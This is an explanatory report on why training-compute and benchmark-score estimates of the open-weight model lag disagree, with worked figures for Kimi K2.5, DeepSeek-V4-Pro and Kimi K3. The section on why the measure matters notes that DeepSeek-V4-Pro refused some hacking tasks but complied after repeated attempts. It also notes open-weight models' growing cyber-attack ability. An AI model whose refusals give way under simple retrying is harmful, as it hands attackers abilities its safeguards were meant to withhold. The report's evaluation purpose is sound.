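# Why training-compute and benchmark estimates of the open-weight lag disagree

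## What the two estimates measure and how far apart they are

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters, or weights, that anyone can download and run. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through a product such as ChatGPT or a programming interface. The most capable models have tended to be closed, with open-weight models following some time later. Researchers estimate this lag either by how long ago closed models first used as much computation in training as a given open-weight model, or by how long ago closed models first scored as well on tests. In 2026 the two estimates can differ by years.

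DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, shows how the two estimates differ. The non-profit research organisation Epoch AI estimates that its training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, a closed model that OpenAI released in March 2023. By these estimates, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used less than half as much training computation as a model three years older. Yet in the same data, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average only about four months behind closed models on test scores.

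Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for GPT-4's training compute is 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have used slightly more than GPT-4. Even then, it would still be 26 months behind Mistral Large, a closed model from February 2024 whose training compute is estimated at 1.1e25 FLOP based on its reported cost.

The four months are an average, and Epoch AI's table has no overall score for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model, but only on hacking. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it performed about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model five months older. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model of its time at such work. Its lag on that test must therefore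 be more than seven months, although AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has few of them.

### Weights, compute and benchmarks

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Publishing them alone does not meet the definition of open-source AI set by the Open Source Initiative, a standard-setting body. Time reported in 2024 that the definition also calls for the data and code used in training, which Meta, for one, does not release with its Llama models. Some open-weight licences also restrict use. For measuring a lag, all that matters is whether people can download the model.

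The same company can publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but in April 2026 it offered Muse Spark only through an interface. OpenAI, whose main models are closed, published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba releases models of both kinds. The leading open-weight developers have also changed. In June 2024 the largest downloadable models came from Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to *Almost half of large-scale models have published, downloadable weights* (Cottier, You and Martemianova, 2024). By early 2026 the highest-scoring ones came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. The lag between open-weight and closed models is a different quantity from the lag between China and the United States, though this change can make them look much alike.

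Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Researchers count it because models trained with more compute are generally more capable, a pattern that *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) traces through several years of research. The same paper notes that models also do better when they can use more compute while answering, which training compute does not include. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) estimates that training compute has grown about fourfold per year since around 2010.

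Benchmarks are standard sets of questions or tasks, in fields such as mathematics, science or programming, that researchers use to score many models in the same way. Each covers a narrow range, so Epoch AI also combines many of them into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Training compute measures how much computation a developer used to train a model, while a benchmark score measures some of what the trained model can do.

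Both estimates can be converted to months in the same way, using a graph with release dates on the horizontal axis and either compute or scores on the vertical axis. The closed frontier is a line that steps up each time a closed model beats all earlier closed models. An open-weight model's lag is the horizontal distance from its release date back to the date when the closed frontier first reached or passed its value. This is the compute lag if the vertical axis shows FLOP and the score lag if it shows scores.

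The vertical distance at a given date is a different quantity, and the number of months it represents depends on how steeply the closed frontier was rising. If closed developers quadruple their compute every year, an open-weight model trained with a quarter of the frontier's compute is one year behind. If they only double it, the same model is two years behind. A lag can therefore grow or shrink because closed developers changed their pace, even if open-weight developers change nothing.

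Epoch AI's table gives both a compute estimate and an ECI score for Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released with open weights in January 2026, so both lags can be calculated for the same model. Its training compute was 5.8e24 FLOP, a little over a quarter of that used for GPT-4, which came out 34 months earlier, so its compute lag is at least 34 months. Its ECI score was 148.2, compared with 126.0 for the first GPT-4. OpenAI's GPT-5 had reached 150.0 in August 2025, so the score lag is at least five and a half months, taking the scores at face value. Both lags could be longer, because an earlier closed model may have reached the same level.

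### How the estimates came apart

The two estimates disagreed less in mid-2024. Cottier and colleagues counted 84 large models with downloadable weights and known training compute. Most were trained with between 1e23 and 1e24 FLOP, well below the largest closed models. A month after that count, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8e25 FLOP, nearly twice the estimate for GPT-4.

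*How Far Behind Are Open Models?*, published in November 2024 by Ben Cottier and others at Epoch AI, compared the benchmark results and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Time reported its main finding as a lag of about one year. The benchmark lag varied considerably by test, and Epoch AI later restated it as a range of 5 to 22 months. The report's best-known case was Llama 3.1 405B, which matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after that version's release.

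The 16-month figure counts forward from a closed model to the first open-weight model that caught up with it. The score lag defined above counts backward from the open-weight model, and it can be much shorter because a model that catches up may also score well above the older one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI measured Llama 3.1 405B at 51% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 33%. Claude 3 Opus, a closed model from March 2024, had scored 48%, within the margin of error of Llama's result, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 56% in June 2024. Counting back from Llama on this one test gives a lag of between one and five months, so a quoted lag is unclear unless it comes with the direction of measurement.

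If the central estimates are right, GPT-4 used less training compute than Llama 3.1 405B, so the Llama model was also less than 16 months behind on compute.

DeepSeek-V3 broke that agreement five months later. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* names it together with Llama 3.1 405B as the first downloadable models comparable to GPT-4 in performance. But DeepSeek-V3 had needed only 3.3e24 FLOP, less than a tenth of Llama's total and about a sixth of GPT-4's. The open-weight models that followed from Chinese developers stayed closer to DeepSeek's scale than to Meta's, as Epoch AI's and Epoch AI's estimates show:

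| Model | Access | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to GPT-4 | Months after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open-weight | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | 1.8 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open-weight | December 2024 | 3.3e24 | 0.16 | 21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open-weight | January 2026 | 5.8e24 | 0.28 | 34 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Open-weight | April 2026 | 9.7e24 | 0.46 | 37 |

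DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro all used less compute than GPT-4, so the months in the right-hand column are lower bounds on their compute lag. Llama 3.1 405B used about four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which came out 21 months later, so an estimate based on the largest open-weight model to date would give a different compute lag from one based on the newest leading model.

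Published score lags moved in the opposite direction. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average at three months, and the May 2026 estimate raised it to four. Some of the apparent fall from a year to a few months probably comes from the change of method, because the three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes most of the time Llama took to catch up with GPT-4. Policy writing sometimes mixes the different versions of the estimate. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing open-weight models, says that the gap has recently narrowed and cites the 2024 figure of 5 to 22 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate, placing the leading closed models less than one year ahead on prominent benchmarks.

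### Why the choice of measure matters

Many readers of these estimates treat the lag as time to prepare. A dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, usually appears first in a closed model, whose developer can monitor use, ban accounts and withdraw the model. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, that model's developer has none of these controls. Hosting sites can delete their copies, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, but other copies remain, and the developer cannot make users install a repaired version. AISI found that safeguards in the open-weight models it tested did little to hinder its tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused some tasks but complied after a few repeated attempts.

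In April 2026 AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, in the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A defender using AISI's own estimate of the lag, 4 to 7 months, would have expected similar ability to be free to download between August and November of that year. A defender using DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute lag would have expected it in spring 2029 at the earliest. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat those particular jumps, but the evidence since then favours the shorter estimate. In October 2026 Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry, whose work appears on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, estimated that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Later that month Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser, published but not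 yet delivered to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

For this purpose, a score lag is the better guide if the tests resemble the ability in question. A defender who relies on the compute lag and is wrong has no defences ready when the model arrives, which is worse than finishing early because the score lag was wrong.

Compute lags are useful for other questions, such as where to set regulatory limits. Some regulation applies only to models above a set amount of training compute. A limit between 9.7e24 and 2.1e25 FLOP would cover GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V4-Pro, although the newer model is far more capable. A compute lag of three years therefore suggests to regulators that strong open-weight models may fall below their limits. The lag is also relevant to whether open-weight developers can keep up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* describes an earlier theoretical argument that the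 gap could shrink even if the developers of cheaper models never raise their spending, because better hardware and algorithms let them do more with the same money each year.

Whether the gap widens or narrows also matters to regulators. Elizabeth Seger of the British think tank Demos told Time that if it widens, safety policy can concentrate on closed models, which will show new abilities first and are easier to regulate. If it narrows, governments have to consider whether and how to regulate open-weight development, which has no central party to regulate. In 2026, an official could conclude that the gap is wide from the compute lag alone, or narrow from the score lag alone.

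The two estimates may disagree for several reasons. Open-weight developers may get more capability out of each unit of compute, and they may train their models towards the public benchmarks. The leading models may also score too close to the maximum for the benchmarks to distinguish them. Finally, some compute figures for closed models may be inferred from benchmark scores.

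## Estimating the lag from training compute

To estimate a compute lag, an analyst first counts the operations used to train the open-weight model. The analyst then chooses closed models to compare it with, works out when they reached the same amount, and converts the uncertainty in the counts into months. Counting is usually easier for open-weight models, because their developers often publish the necessary numbers. Choosing the closed models is harder, and for Kimi K2.5 the choice can change the estimated lag from about 18 months to about 33.

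### Counting operations from parameters and tokens

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a conventional model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also involves working out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter for each token:

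training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP, the same figure Meta reported, according to the public table *Compute-intensive models*.

Many leading open-weight models now have a mixture-of-experts design. They contain a large number of sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Epoch AI therefore counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. According to Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025), Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens. The calculation is:

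6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0e24 FLOP

This agrees with the estimate in Epoch AI's table. Using all 1 trillion parameters would give 9.3e25 FLOP, which is 31 times too high and more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on top of Kimi K2, so an estimate of its training compute has to include both stages. The AI Agent Knowledge Base, an online reference site, lists 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images for K2.5. Together with the 15.5 trillion tokens for K2, that implies about 5.9e24 FLOP, within about 1% of Epoch AI's figure of 5.8e24. Counting only the second stage would halve the total.

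These totals cover the main training run. They leave out most of the later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the compute used for any other model whose outputs served as training data. Epoch AI also doesn't adjust for arithmetic precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one, although the chip can usually do the 16-bit one faster.

### Counting operations from chip-time

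If a developer does not publish its parameters and tokens, an analyst can start from the hardware instead:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. It is typically 30–50% in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips.

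Epoch AI illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, a chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30% utilisation, the total is 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch AI had to assume the utilisation and the number format, which matters because a chip's peak speed depends on how precise its arithmetic is.

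The two methods can be used to check each other. Nvidia trained its open-weight Nemotron-4 340B, which has 340 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens, giving 1.8e25 FLOP. As *Compute-intensive models* notes, Nvidia also reported using up to 6,144 H100 chips at about 41% of their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. Nvidia did not report the training time, but the two methods would agree if all the chips had run for about 85 days. That is plausible but does not confirm the estimate.

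Developers can also use this formula to plan a model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government programme, explains how the developers started with 512 Nvidia B200 chips and about 70 days, calculated how much compute that would provide, and chose a design to fit. An outsider who knew only those two numbers would still have to guess the utilisation. Assuming 50% instead of 30% raises the compute estimate by a factor of 1.7, equivalent to about four months of frontier compute growth at the current rate.

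Epoch AI prefers to count parameters and tokens, since hardware estimates usually involve guesswork, but for closed models it often has to rely on hardware estimates. Its GPT-4 estimate uses secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. For Grok-3, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, it used the training time of a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips and xAI's statements about how Grok-3 compared with earlier models. Some other closed-model figures are inferred from benchmark scores, which makes them unsuitable for testing how compute relates to scores.

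### Matching Kimi K2.5 to a closed model

Direct matching pairs an open-weight model with the first closed model known to have used at least as much training compute. It pairs Kimi K2.5 with GPT-4, which gives a lag of at least 34 months.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) lists GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP. Any closed model that reached K2.5's training compute before GPT-4 must therefore have used between 5.8e24 and 1e25 FLOP.

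An analyst can also compare K2.5 with the next closed model below it in training compute. The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that measuring a score lag from the next model above underestimates it, while measuring from the next model below overestimates it. The same applies to compute. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that a version of GPT-3.5 released by OpenAI in March 2022 used 2.6e24 FLOP, less than half of K2.5's total. If no larger closed model came out before GPT-4, K2.5's compute lag is between 34 and 46 months. Interpolating between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, assuming compute grew at a steady percentage rate, gives about 42 months.

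scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the open and closed models, because this treats both sides alike and does not depend on exactly when a company released a model. The disadvantage is that a smooth line can hide a sudden change of pace.

A simpler version of the trend method needs only one recent closed model and a growth rate, which converts the ratio of the closed model's compute to the open-weight model's into months:

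lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) ÷ log(annual growth factor)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI had earlier recommended a similar figure of four to five times per year, after examining notable models, frontier models, top language models and the largest models of leading companies up to May 2024.

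The current rate describes the five largest language models at any given time, open or closed. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was among the largest models of 2024, so the trend only approximates the closed frontier.

For Kimi K2.5, the methods give these results:

| Method | Closed model | Its compute relative to K2.5 | Result | Result counted from K2.5's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct matching | GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.6 times | At least 34 months | At least 34 months |
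| Ratio divided by growth | GPT-5, August 2025 | 11 times | 18 months | 24 months |
| Ratio divided by growth | Grok 4, July 2025 | 86 times | 33 months | 40 months |

The last column adds the time between the closed model's release and K2.5's. The growth formula gives only how long before the closed model's release the trend would have passed K2.5's compute level. K2.5 came out about six months after GPT-5 and almost seven months after Grok 4, so its lag includes those months as well.

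### Why the results differ

GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out within a month of each other. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5.0e26 FLOP to train Grok 4 and that OpenAI used 6.6e25, less than a seventh as much, to train GPT-5. Both estimates are speculative. GPT-5 still scored slightly higher on the ECI, with 150.0 against 147.4, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The largest closed model is a poor guide to how much compute the best closed model used. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the same point about American and Chinese models, and suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

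Training compute for the best models has also grown unevenly. GPT-5 used about three times as much as GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. If compute had grown five times per year, the increase would have been almost 50-fold. Grok 4 was much closer to that trend. It came out 28 months after GPT-4 and used about 24 times as much compute, which is growth of roughly four times per year.

This makes the 18-month result hard to defend as a compute lag. Counting back 18 months from GPT-5's release implies that closed models first matched K2.5's training compute in February 2024, but GPT-4 had already used more than three times as much by March 2023. Correcting for release dates does not fix this, because it changes the length of the lag but not the matching date. The Grok 4 calculation gives a matching date of about October 2022, which fits the known models because it falls between GPT-3.5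 and GPT-4.

The comparison with GPT-5 is still useful for estimating how much compute a strong model needs. Moonshot trained K2.5 with about one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute, and K2.5 scored only 1.8 points lower on the ECI. But converting the compute ratio into a lag using a growth rate that the best models did not follow gives a misleading estimate.

The right comparison for estimating the compute lag, as defined here, is with the largest closed model at each date, however well it scored. Direct matching also has a practical advantage, because the match for K2.5 depends only on models from 2022 and 2023. The growth method starts from a recent closed model, where compute estimates are weakest. Developers have disclosed little about the compute of these recent models, and Epoch AI has no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

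### Converting uncertainty into months

Epoch AI gives each record in its database a confidence label. Each label stands for a 90% confidence interval around the recorded value:

- "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of about 31.

The formula for the lag also converts these factors into time. When frontier compute grows fivefold each year, a factor of 3 corresponds to about 8 months, a factor of 10 to about 17 months, and a factor of 31 to about 26 months. The lag could be shorter or longer by these amounts.

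The compute estimates for both models in a comparison have errors. Epoch AI labels its estimate for K2.5 "Likely" and its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "Speculative". If the errors are independent, they combine to about 31 months in either direction. Taken literally, the 33-month lag behind Grok 4 could be anything from 2 months to more than 5 years, and the 18-month lag behind GPT-5 would not rule out that K2.5 was ahead. Uncertainty about the growth rate of training compute matters much less. Assuming growth of four or six times per year instead of five changes the GPT-5 result to 21 or 16 months, and the Grok 4 result to 39 or 30 months.

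The labels are broad categories, however, and each reflects the most uncertain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a label can overstate the error of a particular estimate. Epoch AI's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" estimate, while its newer table of models labels the same 2.1e25 FLOP as "Likely". The 90% interval that Epoch AI calculated for GPT-4 is narrower than the range for either label, and corresponds to about 7 months on the low side and 5 or 6 on the high side. An analyst should use the label only when a model has no interval of its own.

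The error in K2.5's compute estimate is probably also smaller than its label indicates, because calculating compute from the reported parameters and tokens gives nearly the same figure. An error of a factor of 3 seems more realistic than a factor of 10, unless one of the reported inputs is wrong.

With direct matching, an error in a compute estimate changes the lag only if it changes which closed model the open-weight model passes. If K2.5 used three times as much compute as estimated, it would still fall short of GPT-4's central estimate, and the lag would still be at least 34 months. If GPT-4 also used as little compute as its interval allows, K2.5 could instead match Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra from December 2023, making the lag about 26 months. The compute estimate for Gemini is itself partly inferred from benchmark scores.

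If the compute estimate for K2.5 were ten times too low, the model would have used 5.8e25 FLOP, and the first closed model with a higher known estimate would be Grok-3, released only 11 months earlier. If the estimate were three times too high, K2.5 would have used less compute than GPT-3.5, and its lag would be at least 46 months. K2.5's compute lag is therefore best stated as about three to four years, with a small chance that it is much shorter.

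### Open-weight models released since July 2026

Before July 2026, the leading open-weight developers had been increasing their training compute more slowly than the frontier trend. DeepSeek used about 2.9 times as much for DeepSeek-V4-Pro as for DeepSeek-V3, released 16 months earlier, which is growth of about 2.2 times per year. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer growing at this pace would fall about six months further behind every year. Epoch AI likewise found in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between open and closed models had grown, though not dramatically.

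Moonshot's Kimi K3 could be a change of direction for open-weight developers. The company announced it on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, from the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot reasoned that open-weight developers had made rapid progress with reinforcement learning and with compute used while answering, but that most of their models had stayed at around 1 trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that the gap to the best closed models would keep widening unless these developers also trained larger models on more data.

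scaling01 points out that K3 has more parameters than the 1.8 trillion attributed to the original GPT-4. This does not mean that Moonshot used more compute to train it. The number that matters is the 104 billion parameters active for each token, given on the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. That is about three times as many as in K2.5 and twice as many as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The count also requires the number of training tokens, which Moonshot does not appear to have published. Each trillion tokens would add about 6.2e23 FLOP, so the total depends heavily on what an analyst assumes:

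| Assumption about K3's training data | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many tokens as Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 9.7e24 | At least 40 months |
| As many tokens as Kimi K2.5, including K2 | 30.5 trillion | 1.9e25 | At least 40 months |
| As many tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2 | 50 trillion | 3.1e25 | About 31 months |
| As many tokens per active parameter as Kimi K2.5 | 99 trillion | 6.2e25 | About 17 months |

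The lags come from direct matching with GPT-4 in the first two rows, Gemini 1.0 Ultra in the third and Grok-3 in the fourth. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1 times per year since 2022. If Moonshot followed that trend, the bottom two rows are more likely. But Moonshot may have settled for a lower ratio, because K3 has so many more active parameters than earlier models that matching K2.5's ratio would have required more than three times as much data.

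K3 may therefore have shortened the compute lag considerably, or it may have used about as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In the last row, K3 would also have used far more compute than Llama 3.1 405B, but its compute lag would still be more than four times the average score lag Epoch AI measured in early 2026.

Moonshot's later Kimi K3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 cannot settle the question because neither appears to have a public token count or compute estimate. Other developers have continued to release smaller models. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models from November unrelated to Moonshot's K2, has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It would have needed about 150 trillion training tokens to reach GPT-4's compute, almost five times as many as Moonshot used for K2 and K2.5 together.

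## Estimating the lag from benchmark scores

To estimate a score lag, an analyst chooses a test, or an index that combines many tests, and lists the best closed-model score at each date. The analyst then finds how much earlier a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score, which requires a rule for what counts as reaching it. This gives the lag for one model. For a general figure, the analyst averages the lags calculated at many dates or score levels.

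A single test is the simplest choice, but it is useful only for a limited time, because at first nearly every model fails it and later every leading model does well. The research firm SemiAnalysis dealt with this in August 2026 by averaging four benchmarks and setting the best result of each era to 100. This shows how far open-weight models trailed within an era, but scores from different eras are not comparable. Measuring a lag over several years requires a scale that stays the same while the tests change.

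### How the ECI combines different tests

Epoch AI builds such a scale by estimating how difficult each test is. It borrows the method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* page, the ECI assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

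- C_m is the capability of model m. This is the number Epoch AI publishes as the model's ECI score.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale as capability.
- α_b is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.
- e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Much weaker models should score near 0% and much stronger ones near 100%.

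Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models of similar strength, but only if their capability is close to its difficulty.

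Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared if other models were tested on both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. It chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. Epoch AI's current version uses Bayesian statistics instead, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

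The equation depends only on differences between capability and difficulty, so the scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the points with the time horizon measured by the organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task takes a human. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

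The ECI calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so two models with the same benchmark scores get the same ECI even if one was trained with far more compute.

A single capability score is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. An open-weight model can therefore have a short lag on the ECI and a long one in the ability that matters to a user.

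Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data and recalculates the index. In October 2025, it described a 7-point gap as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. By May 2026, its revised scores put those two models less than 3 points apart. Analysts should therefore compare only scores from the same version of the index.

### The score lag of Kimi K2.5

Direct matching with GPT-5 puts Kimi K2.5, which has an ECI of 148.2, at least 5.7 months behind. The upper limit is 9.4 months, counted from the release of OpenAI's o3 on 16 April 2025. In the data behind Epoch AI's May 2026 study, o3 scored 147.3, just below K2.5.

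Epoch AI's newer data, from September 2026, narrow this range by including o3-pro, which scored 147.5 in June 2025. Counting from o3-pro gives a lag of 7.6 months. Epoch AI also fitted a straight line to the frontier models released since September 2024. The line reaches K2.5's score around 20 June 2025, which gives a lag of 7.3 months.

K2.5's score has a 90% interval of 146.7 to 149.4. At the bottom of that interval, the first closed model to match it would be o3, and the lag would again be 9.4 months. At the top, the first match would still be GPT-5. A reasonable estimate of the lag is therefore about six to nine months, compared with a compute lag of three to four years.

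Direct matching in the September data gives these results for other open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no ECI score in the May data:

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model to score as high | Score lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 149.2 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 months |
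| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.7 months |

The estimated lag can be very uncertain even when the score looks precise. The 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Matching the ends of that interval to the closed frontier gives lags of 7.5 and 3.1 months, respectively, and this range doesn't allow for errors in the closed models' scores.

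### When a model counts as having caught up

All four lags in the table are longer than the four-month average that Epoch AI reported for early 2026. One reason is that the table treats an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed model only if its ECI is at least as high, while Epoch AI's average uses a looser rule that allows for statistical error.

In their study for Epoch AI, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson calculated a lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI so far and found the most recent date on which the best available model was not significantly better than it. The lag was the time from that date to the day being measured.

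They used bootstrapping to decide whether a difference was significant. They drew many random samples from the full set of benchmark results, with some scores repeated and others left out, and recalculated every model's ECI for each sample. If the open-weight model beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples, they treated it as having plausibly caught up. Comparing the two models within each sample matters because a change in a benchmark's estimated difficulty can move both scores together.

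The 5% rule produced the four-month average. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model's central score to be strictly higher, the average rose to six months. The 5% rule gives a shorter lag because it can match an open-weight model to a newer closed model that scored somewhat better, while the strict rule matches it to an older, weaker one.

If GPT-5's lead over Kimi K2.5 is not significant, the 5% rule skips GPT-5 and uses the next closed model that is clearly better. If that is Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, K2.5's lag falls from 5.7 months to 2.3. In the September data, however, even the top of K2.5's interval is below GPT-5's score, so GPT-5's lead is significant and both rules give 5.7 months.

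The 5% rule gives shorter lags when the data are poor, because a model with few benchmark scores has a wide range of plausible ECI values and is easier to treat as equal to a better model. Testing the model on more benchmarks could lengthen its lag even if its central score stayed the same. The rule is useful for finding the shortest lag that the data cannot rule out, which may be what a cautious defender wants. Six months is the better estimate of the average lag in early 2026.

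### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 averages

Emberson calculated Epoch AI's estimate that the lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025. The more precise figure was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in ECI was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. In the 2026 study, the gap was 8 points, with an interval of 7 to 11.

These results do not show that the lag grew. Four months is well inside the 2025 interval, and the two studies calculated their averages differently. Emberson measured how long open-weight models took to reach each ECI level after the closed frontier did. He also treated scores as equal when the difference was not statistically significant, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, counted as catching up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months.

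Averaging over score levels gives more weight to periods when scores rose quickly. In the September 2026 data, the frontier rose less than 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then almost 13 points in the six months to the release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The average therefore gives those six months more than three times the weight of the previous 15, so the long wait for an open-weight model to match GPT-4 has little effect on it.

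The 2025 method also leaves out any level that open-weight models had not yet reached, however long ago closed models reached it. The day-by-day method counts every day, including days when open-weight models are still behind. Both differences could make the 2025 average lag shorter than a day-by-day average for the same period.

The lag also varied widely within that period. Epoch AI rated Llama 3.1 405B as equal to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of the time, so the lag disappeared until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

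### Converting points into months

A new closed model can immediately widen the gap in ECI points without changing the lag in months. If neither open nor closed developers release a better model, the gap in points stays the same and the lag grows by a day every day.

As with compute, converting the gap into months requires knowing how fast the frontier advances. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has since risen by 14 points per year. The frontier for non-reasoning models, measured from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, rose by 6 points per year.

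When K2.5 came out, the best closed model in the September data was GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 6.9 points higher. If the frontier advances 14 points per year, that gap equals 5.9 months, close to the 5.7 months from direct matching. At 6 points per year, it would have equaled almost 14 months. So if the frontier sped up enough, open-weight models could fall further behind in points while their lag in months shrank.

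The same conversion is a useful check on Epoch AI's 2026 averages. At 14 points per year, the average gap of 8 points corresponds to a lag of about seven months, while the average lag is four months. The matching rule probably explains much of the difference, because it shortens the lag but does not affect the gap in points. The strict rule gives an average lag of six months, which is much closer to seven.

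### Looking back and looking forward

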